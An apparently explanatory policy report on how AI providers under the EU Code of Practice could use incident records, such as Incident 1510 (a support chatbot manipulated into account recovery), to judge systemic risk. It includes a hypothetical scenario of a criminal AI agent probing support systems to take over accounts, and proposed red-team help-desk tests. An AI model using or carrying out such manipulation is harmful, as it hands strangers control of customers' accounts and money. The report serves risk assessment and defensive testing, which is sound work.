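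The danger could still grow with capability, even if each new model were harder to trick than the last. Companies give agents control over accounts because the models have become good enough to deal with customers, and they may hand over more control as the models improve. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, expects many more attacks of this kind. But this argument depends on what companies choose to do with a capable model, so it would probably not be enough under the strict reading that the Code's chairs and vice-chairs favoured.

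A provider could still include the risk in its first list, but keeping it there depends on a scenario that goes well beyond what the incident record describes.

### A scenario and its assumptions

In one possible scenario, banks, phone companies and public bodies in several EU countries use the same general-purpose model for customer support and let it change contact details. A criminal group uses its own AI agent to hold thousands of conversations with these support systems until it finds a kind of request that most of them accept. After testing the method unnoticed for several weeks, the group takes over millions of accounts in one weekend. It intercepts security codes through the phone accounts and uses them to empty bank accounts. The companies shut down their support systems, and many customers cannot access their money for weeks.

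| Part of the scenario | Basis |
|---|---|
| A support agent can start account recovery | Incident 1510 |
| Outsiders use the agent to enter accounts they do not own | Incident 1510 |
| The attacks go unnoticed for weeks | Incident 1510 |
| Many companies use the same model and share its weakness | Assumption |
| The weakness is in the model, not in one company's software | Assumption, and Meta's explanation points the other way |
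| The criminals' agent finds the weakness and adapts to each company | Assumption, with some support from the agents that attacked Hugging Face |
| Access to phone accounts opens bank accounts | Assumption about how banks verify customers |
| The criminals take over millions of accounts in a weekend | Assumption |

The details taken from the incident record make the scenario believable, but the provider has assumed everything that would make the risk systemic. This is acceptable as long as the provider labels these assumptions. Otherwise, a reader may think that a real incident supports the entire scenario.

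The provider can also use the table to choose an evaluation. For example, it could set up a simulated help desk where its model has a password reset tool but no software check behind it. Testers would try to take over accounts, and the provider would measure how often the model sent a code to an unverified address. Repeating the test with an older model would show whether newer models are easier or harder to trick.

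A second experiment would test the link to high-impact capabilities more directly, by having a frontier model and an older one attack the same help desk. If the frontier model succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts and the older one in 5, that would be evidence that the danger depends on frontier capabilities. If the figures were 60 and 57, the provider would have good reason to drop the risk from its list of systemic risks, though it should still warn its customers. The provider should also run the attacks with an address check in place. If success then fell to almost zero, the most effective remedy would be in the customer's software.

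Finally, the provider should record the date of the search, the databases and search terms it used, and what remains unknown. For Incident 1510, the unknowns include the number of victims in the EU and how much persuasion the chatbot needed. The search would also miss similar attacks that companies didn't notice or report. The Instagram case became public because the hackers posted a video and defaced famous accounts, and the total number of victims is known because Meta filed breach notices with US states. A quieter attack on a small firm might have left no public trace.

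### What providers and practitioners do

There is little public evidence on whether or how the Code's signatories search incident databases. Their full Model Reports go to the AI Office, so outsiders can't check. The safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2025 mainly set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as those in biology and cybersecurity. This approach starts with what a model can do and gives incident databases no obvious role in choosing the risks.

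Providers sometimes act on incidents elsewhere. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test runs and found three intrusions. That attack was in the news around the world, so nobody needed a database to hear about it. A database is more likely to help with obscure cases such as the Brazilian court petition.

More is known about other people who work on AI risk. Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 professionals from nine sectors, 31 in video interviews and 11 in writing. Many relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches. In financial services, compliance teams passed around links to news stories. Aside from requests about the researchers' own project, participants most often asked for more incident data and better ways to filter it. An EU policy adviser thought that a central source on how risks change would help with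 updating the Code.

The researchers also surveyed 44 people, 29 of whom had taken part in the consultations. About 90% thought better methods for estimating the impact and trends of incidents were necessary. The researchers told them that answering one question with the new method takes one to two hours, and 35 of the 44 expected to have time for it. These answers probably overstate future use, since people who agree to a survey about incident monitoring are likely to be interested in the subject, and they can easily promise to use a tool without following through.

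The method was less practical for AI safety testers and for technical threat modellers, who work out how someone could misuse or attack a system. Their priorities depend on what models can do and when companies plan to release them. This exception is important because these specialists are the most likely to write a provider's risk scenarios. But the consultations were about a method for classifying trends, which are of little use to a scenario writer. They did not cover whether a detailed causal chain, such as the one behind Incident 1510, would be more helpful. The sample also provides little evidence about the Code's signatories, since only one of the 42 participants came from the technology sector.
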